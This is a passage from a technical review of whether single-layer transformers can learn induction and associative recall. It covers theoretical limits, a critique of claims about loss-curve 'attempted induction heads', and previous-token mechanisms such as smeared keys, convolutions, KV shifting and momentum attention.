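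The proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of functions can label in every possible way. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) extends the method to layers with several heads. The method should also apply to induction, because Alice's bits can assign any combination of answers to Bob's $k$ possible questions. If so, a small layer with a small feed-forward network could not perform induction on arbitrarily long sequences, even with unlimited precision.

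Hampe and colleagues also trained one-layer models with a single head and small feed-forward networks. On lists of 10 pairs from a vocabulary of 20 tokens, accuracy rose from 14% at width 4 to 22% at the largest width. Always predicting the most common value in the list would also score about 22%, so these results are not evidence that the models matched keys. With 100 pairs and 1,000 tokens, accuracy stayed below 0.6%.

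The communication bound does not explain these failures, because ten values from a vocabulary of 20 contain about 43 bits, while a head of width 4 with 32-bit precision allows a message of 384 bits. The small feed-forward networks may not have been able to do the lookup, or training may not have found a solution.

When Hampe and colleagues put each key and its value in the same position, one-layer models of width 16 and 32 learned to recall values from 100 pairs with over 99% accuracy. A single attention layer can therefore learn to match keys and retrieve values, but it has difficulty linking a key to a value in the next position.

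### A limit that no width removes

*Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves a different kind of limit, which holds at any width and precision. It concerns the Endpoint Selection Problem, in which the model sees two tokens followed by a selector (1 or 2) and a fixed query token, "#". The model must return the first token if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2. For example, the answer is "a" for "a b 1 #" and "b" for "a b 2 #".

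A directed graph specifies which pairs can occur. An arrow from "a" to "b" means the model may see "a b". If the graph has no cycles, a single attention head with no feed-forward network can solve the task, because the tokens can be ranked so that the first token in every pair has the lower rank. Selector 1 then favors low-ranked tokens and selector 2 favors high-ranked ones.

This no longer works if the graph has a cycle. The simplest cycle has both "a b" and "b a" as possible pairs. Because the query is always "#", each token contributes a fixed amount to the head's preference for "a" over "b", before the softmax divides by a positive total. Let $P_{ab}$ and $P_{ba}$ be the contributions of the two ordered pairs, including the query token, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ those of the selectors. The head has to satisfy:

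$$P_{ab} + S_1 > 0, \quad P_{ab} + S_2 < 0, \quad P_{ba} + S_1 < 0, \quad P_{ba} + S_2 > 0$$

Adding the first and last inequalities gives $P_{ab} + P_{ba} + S_1 + S_2 > 0$. Adding the middle two gives the opposite, so no head can satisfy all four inequalities. Greater width or precision can change the four terms in the sum but not remove the contradiction. Tesfaye and colleagues extend the argument to longer cycles by merging neighbouring arrows until only two remain.

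By the same reasoning, one attention-only head cannot solve the earlier recall task with two pairs, where the order of the keys acts as the selector. Two heads solved that task, and Tesfaye and colleagues show that two heads in one layer can also solve Endpoint Selection on any graph. Each head has its own softmax total, so the contributions no longer cancel.

In the construction, the first head favors position 1 and the second favors position 2. The selector draws attention away from one of the heads. Selector 2 takes some of the first head's attention but almost none of the second's, which leaves a total weight of about 0.69 on the first token and 0.75 on the second, so the model correctly returns the second. The width can stay fixed at 5, while the precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens in the graph.

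Tesfaye and colleagues also derive the lowest error that one head can achieve on a graph with $E$ arrows:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{|\text{MAS}|}{2E}$$

MAS stands for "maximum acyclic subgraph", the largest set of arrows that contains no cycle. The best possible head gets both selectors right for these arrows and one of the two right for every other arrow. In a ring of eight tokens, removing one arrow breaks the cycle, so the lowest possible error is 1/16. The best trained one-head model matched this. If every ordered pair can occur, the lowest possible error is 1/4, which means 75% accuracy. Trained one-head models reached only about 65% to 72%, while two-head models reached 100%.

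The impossibility result for induction covers a harder, two-hop version of the task. In the sequence "1 a 2 b # 1 #", the model must find the earlier "#" and read the 1 after it, then find the earlier 1 and read the "a" after that. This task is Endpoint Selection with extra fixed tokens, so one attention-only head cannot solve it at any width or precision.

These results apply only to a single layer with one head and no feed-forward network. In the experiments, one head followed by a small feed-forward network reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs with every possible arrow, using about as many parameters as two heads without one. The impossibility result therefore does not cover the one-layer models of Okpekpe and Orvieto, which include a feed-forward network.

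In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) extended the result to more heads. They proved that $k$ heads in one attention-only layer cannot solve induction with $k+1$ hops, whatever the width and precision. But they proved that a single layer with enough heads can compute any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits.

Their construction uses one head for each product in a formula for the function. For the INDEX sequence with $k = 4$, let $e_i$ be 1 if Bob's $i$th token is "?" and 0 otherwise. The answer is then:

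$$e_1 f_1 + e_2 f_2 + e_3 f_3 + e_4 f_4$$

Four heads are therefore enough, without a feed-forward network. Each head checks whether Bob is asking about one particular bit and whether that bit is 1. As in the two-pair example, the number of heads grows with the number of pairs, and no head is an induction head.

### Matching several preceding tokens

Research on Markov chains, in which each token depends on a fixed number $k$ of tokens before it, has produced similar results about depth. To predict the next token from context alone, a model has to find earlier places where the last $k$ tokens appeared in the same order and count what came next. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary induction averaged over all earlier matches.

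Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, proved a limit on one-layer transformers with feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors. To match three preceding tokens with an error of at most $1/(3T)$ on sequences of length $T$, a model with $H$ heads and width $d$ must satisfy:

$$2pH + dp + 2 \;\ge\; \frac{T}{3}$$

This bound is just as loose for models of ordinary size. One head of width 2,048 with 32-bit precision satisfies it for sequences up to about 197,000 tokens long.

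Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues also proved that three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* reduces this to two layers. In the three-layer construction, a head combines the last $k$ tokens into a single vector, with a different weight for each distance. Different strings then produce different vectors, so a later head can compare whole strings at once. Matching longer strings therefore requires more precision but no additional layers. In the experiments of Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, two-layer models with one head per layer learned to use four preceding tokens, and three-layer models learned to use eight.

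## The case that one-layer training shows an attempted induction head

The size bounds don't rule out a one-layer transformer of ordinary width solving MQAR, but the ones that Okpekpe and Orvieto trained failed. Partway through training, the loss of one model changed suddenly while its accuracy stayed nearly flat. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that attention was trying to form induction heads at that moment. The idea has some appeal because an induction head would solve the task and two-layer transformers do solve it, but the only evidence they give is a loss curve.

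### The experiment

Okpekpe and Orvieto mainly wanted to know whether recurrent models do worse than transformers at recall because of what they can express or because they are hard to train. They did more than 3,000 training runs, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Their main comparison covered two attention-based and four recurrent architectures, each tested with one layer and with two. Every layer had a feed-forward network. They tried six widths, from 64 to 2,048.

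They trained a separate model for each of the four MQAR sizes and tested it on the same size:

| Sequence length | Pairs | Sequences per training step | Accuracy if the model gets one pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 512 | 25% |
| 128 | 8 | 512 | 12.5% |
| 256 | 16 | 256 | 6.25% |
| 512 | 64 | 128 | 1.6% |

They trained each configuration for 50 epochs, or full passes through the data, and repeated it with three random seeds. For every combination of architecture, width and length, they tried a range of learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment) and reported the accuracy at the best one. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore an unlikely reason for the one-layer transformer's failure, especially as two-layer attention worked across a wide range of rates.

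### Two layers solve the task and one layer guesses

Two-layer attention solved every setting. Even the narrowest model, with a width of 64, recalled all 64 pairs in the longest sequences, and adding more layers did not improve the results. One-layer attention failed in every setting, even when made wider. On average it got one pair right per sequence, whether the sequence contained 4 pairs or 64.

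Okpekpe and Orvieto read this as a sign of limited memory, citing the lower bound of Sanford and colleagues, but that explanation fits poorly with their own results. The bound depends on the product of heads, width and precision, so increasing the width from 64 to 2,048 gives the model 32 times as much memory. If memory were the limit, the wider models should have recalled more pairs.

One correct pair per sequence is no evidence that the model matched any key to its value, because guessing explains the number better. If a model answers each of $k$ queries with a random value from the sequence, each answer has a $1/k$ chance of being right, so the model averages one correct answer whatever $k$ is. The revised abstract also describes one-layer performance as no better than random guessing, which is true only for guesses among the values in the sequence. A guess from the whole vocabulary would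 be right once in 8,192 tries.

### The sudden change in the loss

Okpekpe and Orvieto plot training curves for one setting, with 256 tokens and 16 pairs. No width solved the task for the transformer, so they plot the widest transformer they tried, with a width of 2,048. Its test loss stays fairly level, changes suddenly and then levels off again.

They call this change a "loss drop" in the introduction but a "bump" in the caption and the discussion of the curves. They probably mean a fall, because they compare it to the formation of induction heads in deeper models, which they say causes "a noticeable drop in the training loss". Olsson and colleagues also used "bump" for a period of faster improvement. But the text does not say how large the change was or at which step it happened, and it does not rule out a brief rise before or after the fall.

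The accuracy curve may also be less flat than it looks. An untrained model would answer about 0.01% of the queries correctly. If this model ended up recalling one pair in 16 correctly, like the other one-layer transformers, its accuracy must have risen to about 6%. Such a rise is easy to miss on an axis from 0 to 100%. If it happened at the same time as the fall in the loss, the model probably learned to guess among the values in the sequence, which doesn't require matching keys.

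The plotted runs also don't quite fit the described set-up. The horizontal axis extends to 50,000 steps, but 50 epochs with 256 sequences per step would take only about 19,500 steps, and even the smallest batch size, 128, would take about 39,000. Either these runs used other settings or the axis uses a different definition of a step. The change in the loss is still real, but the mismatch makes the result harder to reproduce.

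A more serious gap is that the plot includes no two-layer transformer. Its other two curves are for one-layer Mamba and Hyena models, so the resemblance to induction-head formation comes from comparing the one-layer transformer with language models that Olsson and colleagues trained on ordinary text. A two-layer transformer trained on the same MQAR sequences would be a much better comparison. If its loss first fell at about the same step and by the same amount as the one-layer model's, then fell again as accuracy rose, the first fall could not be due to a complete induction circuit.

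### What an "attempt" could mean

Okpekpe and Orvieto hypothesise that during the change, attention "attempts to form induction heads", but that one layer "lacks the expressivity needed to effectively leverage this mechanism". They base this hypothesis on earlier work by Olsson and colleagues.

Okpekpe and Orvieto have also given this claim less prominence over time. In the abstract of their 2025 workshop paper, they wrote that the training dynamics of one-layer transformers "surprisingly resemble the formation of induction heads". They made the same claim in the abstract of the August 2025 preprint, but removed it from the abstract when they revised the preprint in October. In the new abstract, they mention induction heads only to say that the dynamics of one-layer recurrent models do *not* resemble their formation. The claim about transformers remains in the introduction, the discussion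 of the curves and the conclusions. The preprint's online listing still displays the August abstract.

Training only adjusts weights to lower the loss, so "attempted" can't be taken literally. The most direct interpretation is that some head began to show the attention pattern of an induction head. The earlier argument about attention scores shows that a head in a plain one-layer transformer can do this only within strict limits.

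Suppose that a sequence has $k$ pairs, and that the queried key is equally likely to be in any of them. Let $s_j$ be a head's score for the value in pair $j$. Swapping the queried key with the key of another pair leaves all these scores unchanged, because a first-layer head cannot tell which key comes before a value. Only the softmax total can change. Call it $Z_j$ when the queried key is in pair $j$. This total always includes the terms for all $k$ values, so the head's average attention to the correct value satisfies:

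$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z_j} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} e^{s_m}} \;=\; \frac{1}{k}$$

With 16 pairs, no head in the layer can put more than an average of 6.25% of its attention on the correct value. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the values, without matching anything, already reaches this limit. Longer training or a wider model cannot raise it.

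The hypothesis is therefore wrong about what limits one-layer models. They can easily copy a value that a head attends to, as the copying heads of Elhage and colleagues show, but they cannot attend to the correct value. If a head did find it, the rest of the layer could use it and accuracy would rise. In an ablation, Okpekpe and Orvieto raise one-layer accuracy from 2% to 99% by adding a short convolution before attention, which also suggests that the model lacks only information about neighbouring tokens.

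A weaker version of the hypothesis is that one part of the induction circuit formed without the others. The three changes that built the circuit in the two-layer model of Muşat and colleagues would not be equally useful in one layer:

- A previous-token head would write its tags too late for any other head to read them, so forming one would not help with recall.
- A head that matches the query to the earlier copy of the same key would find the key, and copying from there would promote the key instead of its value.
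- A head that attends to values and copies them would lower the loss even without knowing which value is correct.

Learning to copy values is the change most likely to lower the loss by itself. An induction head needs to copy, so in a loose sense the model would have learned part of one. But one-layer language models also develop copying heads, and researchers don't usually call those failed induction heads. If copying is all the model learned, calling the result an "attempted induction head" adds little to saying that the model learned which tokens could be answers.

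### The measurements that are missing

Okpekpe and Orvieto report no attention maps, prefix-matching scores or head ablations for the one-layer transformer, so they infer a mechanism from the shape of a loss curve. The study they build on, by Olsson and colleagues, instead measured induction heads directly and gave six lines of evidence for their role in in-context learning, drawing on more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture in ways that shifted when induction heads could form, and found that the improvement in in-context learning shifted with them. Even so, they called the evidence for large models mainly correlational and warned of "subtle confounds".

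Similar measurements on a one-layer model would take little compute. Researchers could save the model just before and after the loss falls, and compare how much attention each query gives to the earlier copy of its key, to the correct value and to the other values. If attention to all the values grows evenly, the model has learned to copy without matching. If attention to the earlier key grows, the model has learned some matching, even though this does not lead it to the value. Researchers could restore the old attention weights in the later model to test whether the change in attention caused the fall in the loss.

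Olsson and colleagues also compared models by their predictions instead of their average loss. At many points in training, they recorded each model's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, then reduced these lists of losses to two dimensions so that each model's training could be plotted as a path. Applied to MQAR, this method could show whether the one-layer model's predictions move in the same direction as a two-layer model's do when its induction heads form. Average loss can't show this, because two models can have similar dips while improving on different tokens.

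The paper says its code is public but gives no address. Anyone who wanted to run these tests would probably have to start from the open-source code of *Zoology*, which it builds on, and recreate the settings from the appendix.

The nearest independent check comes from Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*. They trained models on a single-query version of associative recall with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. As in Okpekpe and Orvieto's study, two-layer attention solved the task and one-layer attention failed to learn it. Arora, Rathi and colleagues used separate vocabularies for keys and values and much narrower models, with widths from 16 to 256, so the failure does not depend on one particular set-up. They do not show a loss curve for the one-layer transformer, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the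 sudden change.

They did show what direct evidence of a mechanism looks like. They replaced the relevant key in a sequence with a different token, which removed the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original internal vector at one position, between the first and second layers, and checked whether the correct answer came back. In a two-layer transformer of width 64, the average probability of the correct answer changed as follows:

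| Condition | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Original sequence | 99.9% |
| Key replaced | 5.5% |
| Vector restored at the key | 4.3% |
| Vector restored at the query | 6.4% |
| Vector restored at the value | 99.9% |

Only the vector at the value's position restored the answer. By the end of the first layer, the model had therefore copied information about the key to the position of its value, as the induction circuit requires. The same test would be pointless on a plain one-layer transformer, because attention reads the value's vector before any other position has written to it. For that model, the better test is to measure attention before and after the loss changes.

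Arora, Rathi and colleagues also tested models on a second task, in which a random grammar generates the sequences and related tokens need not be adjacent. At width 256, one-layer attention reached 74.69% accuracy, compared with 96.25% for two layers. A model can get many answers right by memorising common pairings, because the grammar uses only 20 tokens and makes some pairings more common than others, so the one-layer score need not indicate partial induction.

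### Why one-layer language models showed no bump

The one-layer language model of Olsson and colleagues showed no bump, though language models might also show some sign of partial induction heads if one-layer attention tended to form them. The different outcome on MQAR could come from the architecture, the data or the way researchers measured the loss.

The architecture is the least likely explanation. The transformers in the MQAR study have a feed-forward network after attention, which could in principle produce a sudden change. But Hoogland and colleagues noticed a bump in a one-layer language model that had no feed-forward network, so a bump does not require one.

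The data differ much more. On ordinary text, a one-layer model can improve in many small ways, by learning which words are common, which words follow each other and which skip-trigrams are useful. These gains overlap, so the loss tends to fall smoothly. In MQAR, the pairs are random and change with every sequence, so none of this knowledge helps. The loss can stay level until the model learns some way to use the current sequence, and even a crude method would then produce a visible drop. Similarly, the models of Edelman and colleagues made uniform predictions until they learned to use token frequencies.

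The way loss is measured probably adds to the contrast. Studies of recall often count only the loss on the answers to queries, as Arora, Rathi and colleagues do, whereas a language model's loss is averaged over all tokens. In the *Zoology* analysis of real text, 6.4% of tokens called for recall, so an improvement of 1 nat on those tokens alone would lower the average loss by only 0.064 nats. Averaging could therefore hide the smaller improvement that one layer can make, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the bump was still visible in the deeper language models.

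Researchers could test these explanations by tracking a one-layer language model's loss during training, measured only on tokens that repeat an earlier pair. A sudden fall would mean that the average loss had hidden the same effect. A smooth decline would suggest that the sudden change depends on MQAR's random pairs.

### Sudden changes without an induction circuit

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) had already described abrupt in-context learning in a one-layer transformer, although Okpekpe and Orvieto write that, to the best of their knowledge, earlier work had observed this kind of change only in transformers with several layers. The 2024 model was trained on a classification task. It memorised the training data when they had too little variety, but with enough variety it abruptly learned during training to use the examples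 in its context. Unlike the MQAR model, it acquired this ability, although it later lost it because of regularisation, which penalises large weights or otherwise restrains a model. A single attention layer can therefore learn suddenly without the two-head circuit.

Deeper transformers can also go through several distinct changes during training. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained transformers to work out a task from examples in the context and apply it to a new query. The models acquired this ability in multiple phases, with a different circuit emerging in each. Even when a change during training reflects a new mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model to identify it.

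The loss can also fall without any recall in models with more than one layer. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) compared a transformer with two recurrent models on a recall task. After 20,000 steps, a recurrent model with a matrix as its state had a loss of 1.38. The transformer's loss had fallen to 7.51, but the model showed no recall. A wider search tested transformers with two, four and six layers and up to 44.6 million parameters, in 33 runs of up to 60,000 steps. None exceeded 9.4% recall.

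Those transformers had enough layers for an induction circuit, so the limits of a single layer cannot explain their failure. *Constant-Memory Recall* shows that a transformer can get better at predicting the answers on average while remaining almost unable to recall them. It is only a partial parallel to the MQAR result, because it does not describe the transformer's loss as falling suddenly.

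## The case that one layer is enough once it can see the previous token

The previous-token head in the usual induction circuit only moves information forward by one position, which a much simpler mechanism can also do. Several researchers have built this shift into the attention layer, and their one-layer models solve recall tasks that plain one-layer attention fails.

### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues made one of the smallest such changes. They let each head $h$ blend every key with its predecessor:

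$$\tilde{\mathbf{k}}_j = w_h\,\mathbf{k}_j + (1-w_h)\,\mathbf{k}_{j-1}, \qquad w_h = \sigma(a_h)$$

Here $a_h$ is a learned number for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key. The head is an ordinary attention head when $w_h$ is 1, and it matches each token only by the token before it when $w_h$ is 0.

The sequences C 7 A 6 C and A 7 C 6 C showed earlier why a plain first-layer head cannot perform induction. Suppose that a head with smeared keys has $w_h = 0.1$, and that the query for C scores 10 against the original key of C and 0 against any other. With a start marker in front of each sequence, the scores are:

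| Sequence | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C 7 A 6 C | 1 | **9** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A 7 C 6 C | 0 | 0 | 1 | **9** | 1 |

In the first sequence, the key at the 7 is now 90% the key of C, so it scores 9 and gets 99.9% of the head's attention. In the second sequence, the 6 follows the C, so the head attends to the 6.

The size of the blend matters because at $w_h = 0.5$, both Cs and the correct value would score 5, and the head would split its attention almost equally among the three. The head also uses the same matrix for both parts of the blended key, so it can distinguish "C is here" from "C came just before" only by the strength of the match. The usual two-head circuit avoids this problem because the previous-token head can write its tags into a separate part of the vector.

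One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, which plain one-layer models had not. Models with two or more layers and smeared keys developed it earlier in training than their plain counterparts. Those deeper models could build the full circuit even without smeared keys, so the earlier start suggests that forming the previous-token head normally accounts for part of the delay.

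Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly improved in-context learning. They rate the evidence for this as medium for small models and weak for large ones, which might also use other mechanisms. The in-context learning score measures predictions, not attention, so the improvement alone does not prove that the one-layer heads matched prefixes.

### A short convolution before attention

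A short convolution is a more flexible way to mix neighbouring tokens. A causal filter of width $W$ replaces each vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ with a weighted sum of itself and the vectors just before it:

$$(F * \mathbf{x})_i = \sum_{j=0}^{W-1} F_j\,\mathbf{x}_{i-j}$$

In *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put separate filters on the queries, keys and values of an attention layer and proved that one such layer with a single head can solve associative recall. The key filter only has to delay its input by one position, so that the 7 gets the key of the C before it. The scores have to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length to keep the attention focused, but the width can stay the same.

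The construction also extends to matching several preceding tokens. To find an earlier "a b" and return what followed it, the model needs a query at the final "b" that also encodes the "a". A filter on the queries adds the "a", and a filter on the keys does the same for each earlier pair.

Li and colleagues trained one-layer models with filters of width 3 on MQAR. The best of three runs in each setting reached 100% accuracy at every sequence length and model width they tried, though they tried only widths of 32, 64 and 128. After training on sequences of 128 tokens, the models kept 100% accuracy on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, while the accuracy of the other architectures fell sharply.

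This is good evidence that the models matched keys. They had no feed-forward network in these experiments, so they could not have stored the whole context for one to search, as Hampe and colleagues' construction does.

In a preprint version of their study, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *When recalling in-context, Transformers are not SSMs*, tested which part of the attention layer needs the filter. They put a convolution before the matrices that compute the queries, keys and values, in a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward network:

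| Where the convolution acts | Accuracy on MQAR |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (plain attention) | 2% |
| Queries, keys and values | 99% |
| Keys only | 99% |
| Values only | 99% |
| Queries only | 2% |

The 2% figures probably come from the longest sequences, where guessing among the 64 values would be right 1.6% of the time. If so, a filter on the queries alone leaves the model guessing.

A filter on the keys works for the same reason as smeared keys. At the final C, a filter on the queries only adds information about the preceding tokens, which are irrelevant to the answer. The key at the 7 still contains no information about the C before it, so with $k$ pairs, a head's average attention to the correct value still cannot exceed $1/k$.

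A key filter adds no heads, width or precision, so its success is further evidence that lack of memory was not why the plain model failed.

### Why a filter on the values alone is puzzling

Success with a filter on the values is harder to explain. A plain head can easily attend from the final C to the earlier C. A causal filter on the values would add the tokens before that C to what the head copies, but the answer comes after it. In the sequence A 6 I 9 C 7, the head would retrieve a mixture of C, 9 and perhaps I, but not the answer, 7.

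Li and colleagues prove that one layer can perform recall if a look-ahead filter takes the value at each position from the next token and leaves the keys unchanged. The query then attends equally to the two copies of C. The earlier copy returns the 7, and the final copy returns nothing because no token follows it. Doubling the values compensates for the half of the attention that goes to the final copy.

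They also prove that, for a simplified layer with a filter only on the values, every sufficiently accurate solution is close to this one. The theorem allows bidirectional filters and implies that a causal filter would fail in that layer.

Okpekpe and Orvieto describe their filter only as a "1D convolution", which doesn't settle whether it was causal. They credit Li and colleagues with inspiring the ablation, but that work defines its filters as causal in one place and uses forward-looking value filters in another. The pattern of results is more informative:

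| Type of filter | Keys only | Values only | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Should succeed | Should fail | Should fail |
| Two-sided | Should succeed | Should succeed | Should fail |
| Reported result | 99% | 99% | 2% |

The results are consistent with a two-sided filter, which is what a convolution layer computes if it pads both ends of the sequence equally. A causal filter might still help if a nonlinear function followed it. The vector at the 7 could then encode the combination "C, then 7", and a head could collect all such combinations for the feed-forward network to search. But the head would have to pack up to 64 pairs into its output, so this seems less likely. Repeating the test with padding only on the left would show whether the filter needs to be two-sided.

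A two-sided filter could also leak answers. In a language model, it would reveal the token the model is supposed to predict. In the standard MQAR layout, the answers do not appear after the queries, so looking one token ahead does not reveal them. If a version of the data included them there, a model with a value filter could read the answer from the next position, and its 99% score would not reflect recall.

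Even without a leak, the forward-looking solution does not have the attention pattern of an induction head. Its head attends to the earlier C rather than the 7, so it would recall every pair but score close to zero on the prefix-matching test of Olsson and colleagues. The key filter produces the usual pattern, although both solutions in effect pair the key of C with the value of 7.

### KV shifting attention

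Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, designed a layer around this pairing. They rule out taking the value of the next token, because a language model has not yet seen the next token when it makes a prediction. Their layer instead lets each head blend both its keys and its values with those of the previous position:

$$\hat{\mathbf{k}}_i = a_1\mathbf{k}_i + a_2\mathbf{k}_{i-1}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{v}}_i = b_1\mathbf{v}_i + b_2\mathbf{v}_{i-1}$$

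Training sets the four numbers for each head. Smeared keys are the special case in which $a_1$ and $a_2$ are positive and add up to 1, and the values are not blended. The ideal setting for induction is $a_1 = 0$, $a_2 = 1$, $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, which makes the head match on the previous token and copy the current one.

Xu and colleagues define an ideal induction head as:

$$\mathrm{IH}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}_L \cdot \mathbf{x}_{s-1}}{\sigma} - m\,|L-s|\right)\mathbf{x}_s$$

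The head compares the last token, $\mathbf{x}_L$, with the token before each position $s$, then copies what is at $s$. The constant $\sigma$ controls how sharply the head focuses on matches, and the term with $m$ gives more weight to recent ones. One KV-shifting layer with a single head provably computes this function exactly, assuming unlimited precision. The two-layer construction used for comparison only approximates the function, and it needs twice the width because it has to carry the previous token alongside the current one.

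The experiment used random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which any token that appeared again had the same successor as before. The models had feed-forward networks, a width of 1,024 and about 20 million parameters outside the embeddings. A plain one-layer transformer had difficulty learning the task. A one-layer model with KV shifting learned it perfectly, and much faster than a plain two-layer model with twice as many parameters. A plain four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one.

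KV shifting probably helps with induction specifically rather than improving learning in general. It neither helped nor hurt on a second task, in which the models had to memorise about 200 fixed rules of the form "after these two tokens, predict this one".

The fast learning depends partly on the starting point. Xu and colleagues draw $a_1$ and $b_1$ at random between 0 and 1, so some heads start close to the ideal setting for induction. They note that a lucky draw can give a model some induction ability before training. A plain two-layer model, by contrast, has to learn the previous-token head from scratch.

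They also trained a language model with 2.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and examined the learned numbers in its 128 sets of keys and values. In 102 sets, the key and the value came mainly from the same token. In 17, the key came mainly from the previous token and the value from the current one, as induction requires. The other nine had the reverse pattern, which retrieves the token before a match. Only a minority of sets therefore learned the induction setting, although an ordinary induction circuit could also have formed across the model's many layers.

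### Momentum Attention

Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, adds the previous token in a different form. The layer computes the change from one query to the next, which Maitra calls momentum, and adds a multiple $\gamma$ of it to the query. It does the same for the keys and leaves the values alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{q}}_t = (1+\gamma)\mathbf{q}_t - \gamma\,\mathbf{q}_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{k}}_j = (1+\gamma)\mathbf{k}_j - \gamma\,\mathbf{k}_{j-1}$$

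The simplest explanation of the recall results is that the key at the 7 now contains the key of the C before it, though Maitra presents this as a physical system with a conservation law. Maitra calls the contribution from the C's key a "Ghost Key".

The minus sign may seem to work against induction, since a match with the previous token would lower the score. Training can get around this by making identical tokens score *negatively* against each other. Suppose that a match scores $-m$ before the change. Counting only matches for the final C and ignoring position encodings, the scores become:

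$$\text{at the 7: } \gamma(1+\gamma)\,m, \qquad \text{at the earlier C: } -(1+\gamma)^2 m$$

With $\gamma = 4$, these are $20m$ and $-25m$, so the head can attend to the 7 and avoid the earlier C.

Maitra's main proof is less convincing because it relies on the product of $\mathbf{q}_{t-1}$ and $\mathbf{k}_{j-1}$, which is large when the tokens before positions $t$ and $j$ match. With this product, the head would attend to an earlier copy of the current token in a similar context. Induction requires attending to the token after that copy, which needs the product of $\mathbf{q}_t$ and $\mathbf{k}_{j-1}$, as in the calculation above.

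In the main one-layer experiment, the model had four heads, a width of 64 and a feed-forward network. It saw 14 pairs from a vocabulary of 64 tokens and had to answer one query. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 500 test sequences depended strongly on $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.2% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 18.2% | 37.2% | 70.2% | 79.6% | 83.4% |

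The steady rise is better evidence than the peak alone, because it links recall to the amount of information from the previous token. But the plain model is a weak baseline. Guessing among the 14 values would give about 7%, so at 1.2% the model had not learned which tokens could be answers. The 83.4% is also the best result from 33 settings, each run with a single random seed. Accuracy varied between 75% and 83% for the settings from $\gamma = 2$ to 6.5, and those differences may be mostly noise.

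Maitra also reports that the best value of $\gamma$ falls as the number of layers $N$ rises, roughly as $4.17 \times N^{-0.74}$. This would make sense if extra layers supplied some of the same information. But several of the paper's references have placeholder identification numbers, so its claims need more checking than usual. The basic one-layer result is still plausible because it agrees with the results for smeared keys, key filters and KV shifting.

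### Two heads in sequence

Another way to add the missing step is to keep ordinary attention and let one head in a block read the output of another. A small informal study, posted online in 2026, compared three models: a one-layer model with two parallel heads, a one-layer model whose two heads ran in sequence, and a two-layer model. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the two heads, the one-layer models compute, in outline:

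$$\text{parallel: } \mathbf{x} + h_1(\mathbf{x}) + h_2(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{sequential: } \mathbf{x} + h_1(\mathbf{x}) + h_2\big(\mathbf{x} + h_1(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Each training sequence was a random block of 16 to 48 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 256 and repeated several times. The author measured an induction score, much like the prefix-matching score, and the loss on the second half of each sequence, which the model could predict from earlier repetitions. The author reports similar results across several random seeds.

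The parallel model's loss fell from about 5.7 to 2.8 nats and then stayed level. Its induction score never rose above about 0.06. In the attention maps, both heads spread their attention over positions roughly one block back. This improves predictions without matching the current token, because the right answer is often somewhere in that region.

A loss of 2.8 is equivalent to choosing between about 16 equally likely tokens. If all block lengths were equally common, guessing evenly among the tokens in the block would give a loss of about 3.4. The parallel model did better, which supports the author's explanation that it used position to narrow down the options. The result also shows that a one-layer model's loss can fall substantially with almost no induction.

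The sequential model formed an induction pattern slightly earlier in training than the two-layer model. The two-layer model soon overtook it and developed sharper attention. Between about 530 and 620 million training tokens, the two-layer model's induction score dipped and then jumped, and its loss fell almost to zero. The sequential model showed only a small ripple during that period. The author suspects that the two-layer model benefited from the normalisation step between its heads, but did not isolate this effect.

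All three models learned to copy tokens that they attended to, but only the two in which one head could read the other's output learned to match tokens properly. In separate tests, corrupting the inputs to the keys raised the loss more than corrupting the inputs to the queries or values, as K-composition predicts.

A commenter pointed out that each sequence in the data repeats a single block, so a model could work out the block's length and copy from that distance back without matching individual tokens. The author accepted this weakness, but replied that the attention patterns, induction score and ablations would reveal such a shortcut.

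On periodic data, the induction score cannot distinguish an induction head from a head that counts back by the length of the block. If the block has length $P$ and the current position is $i$, both attend to position $i - P + 1$. The key ablation and the token-matching patterns in the weights are better evidence. The block length also varies, so a model would still have to compare tokens to work it out. Irregularly spaced repetitions, as in MQAR, would distinguish the two strategies.

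### Is this composition under another name?

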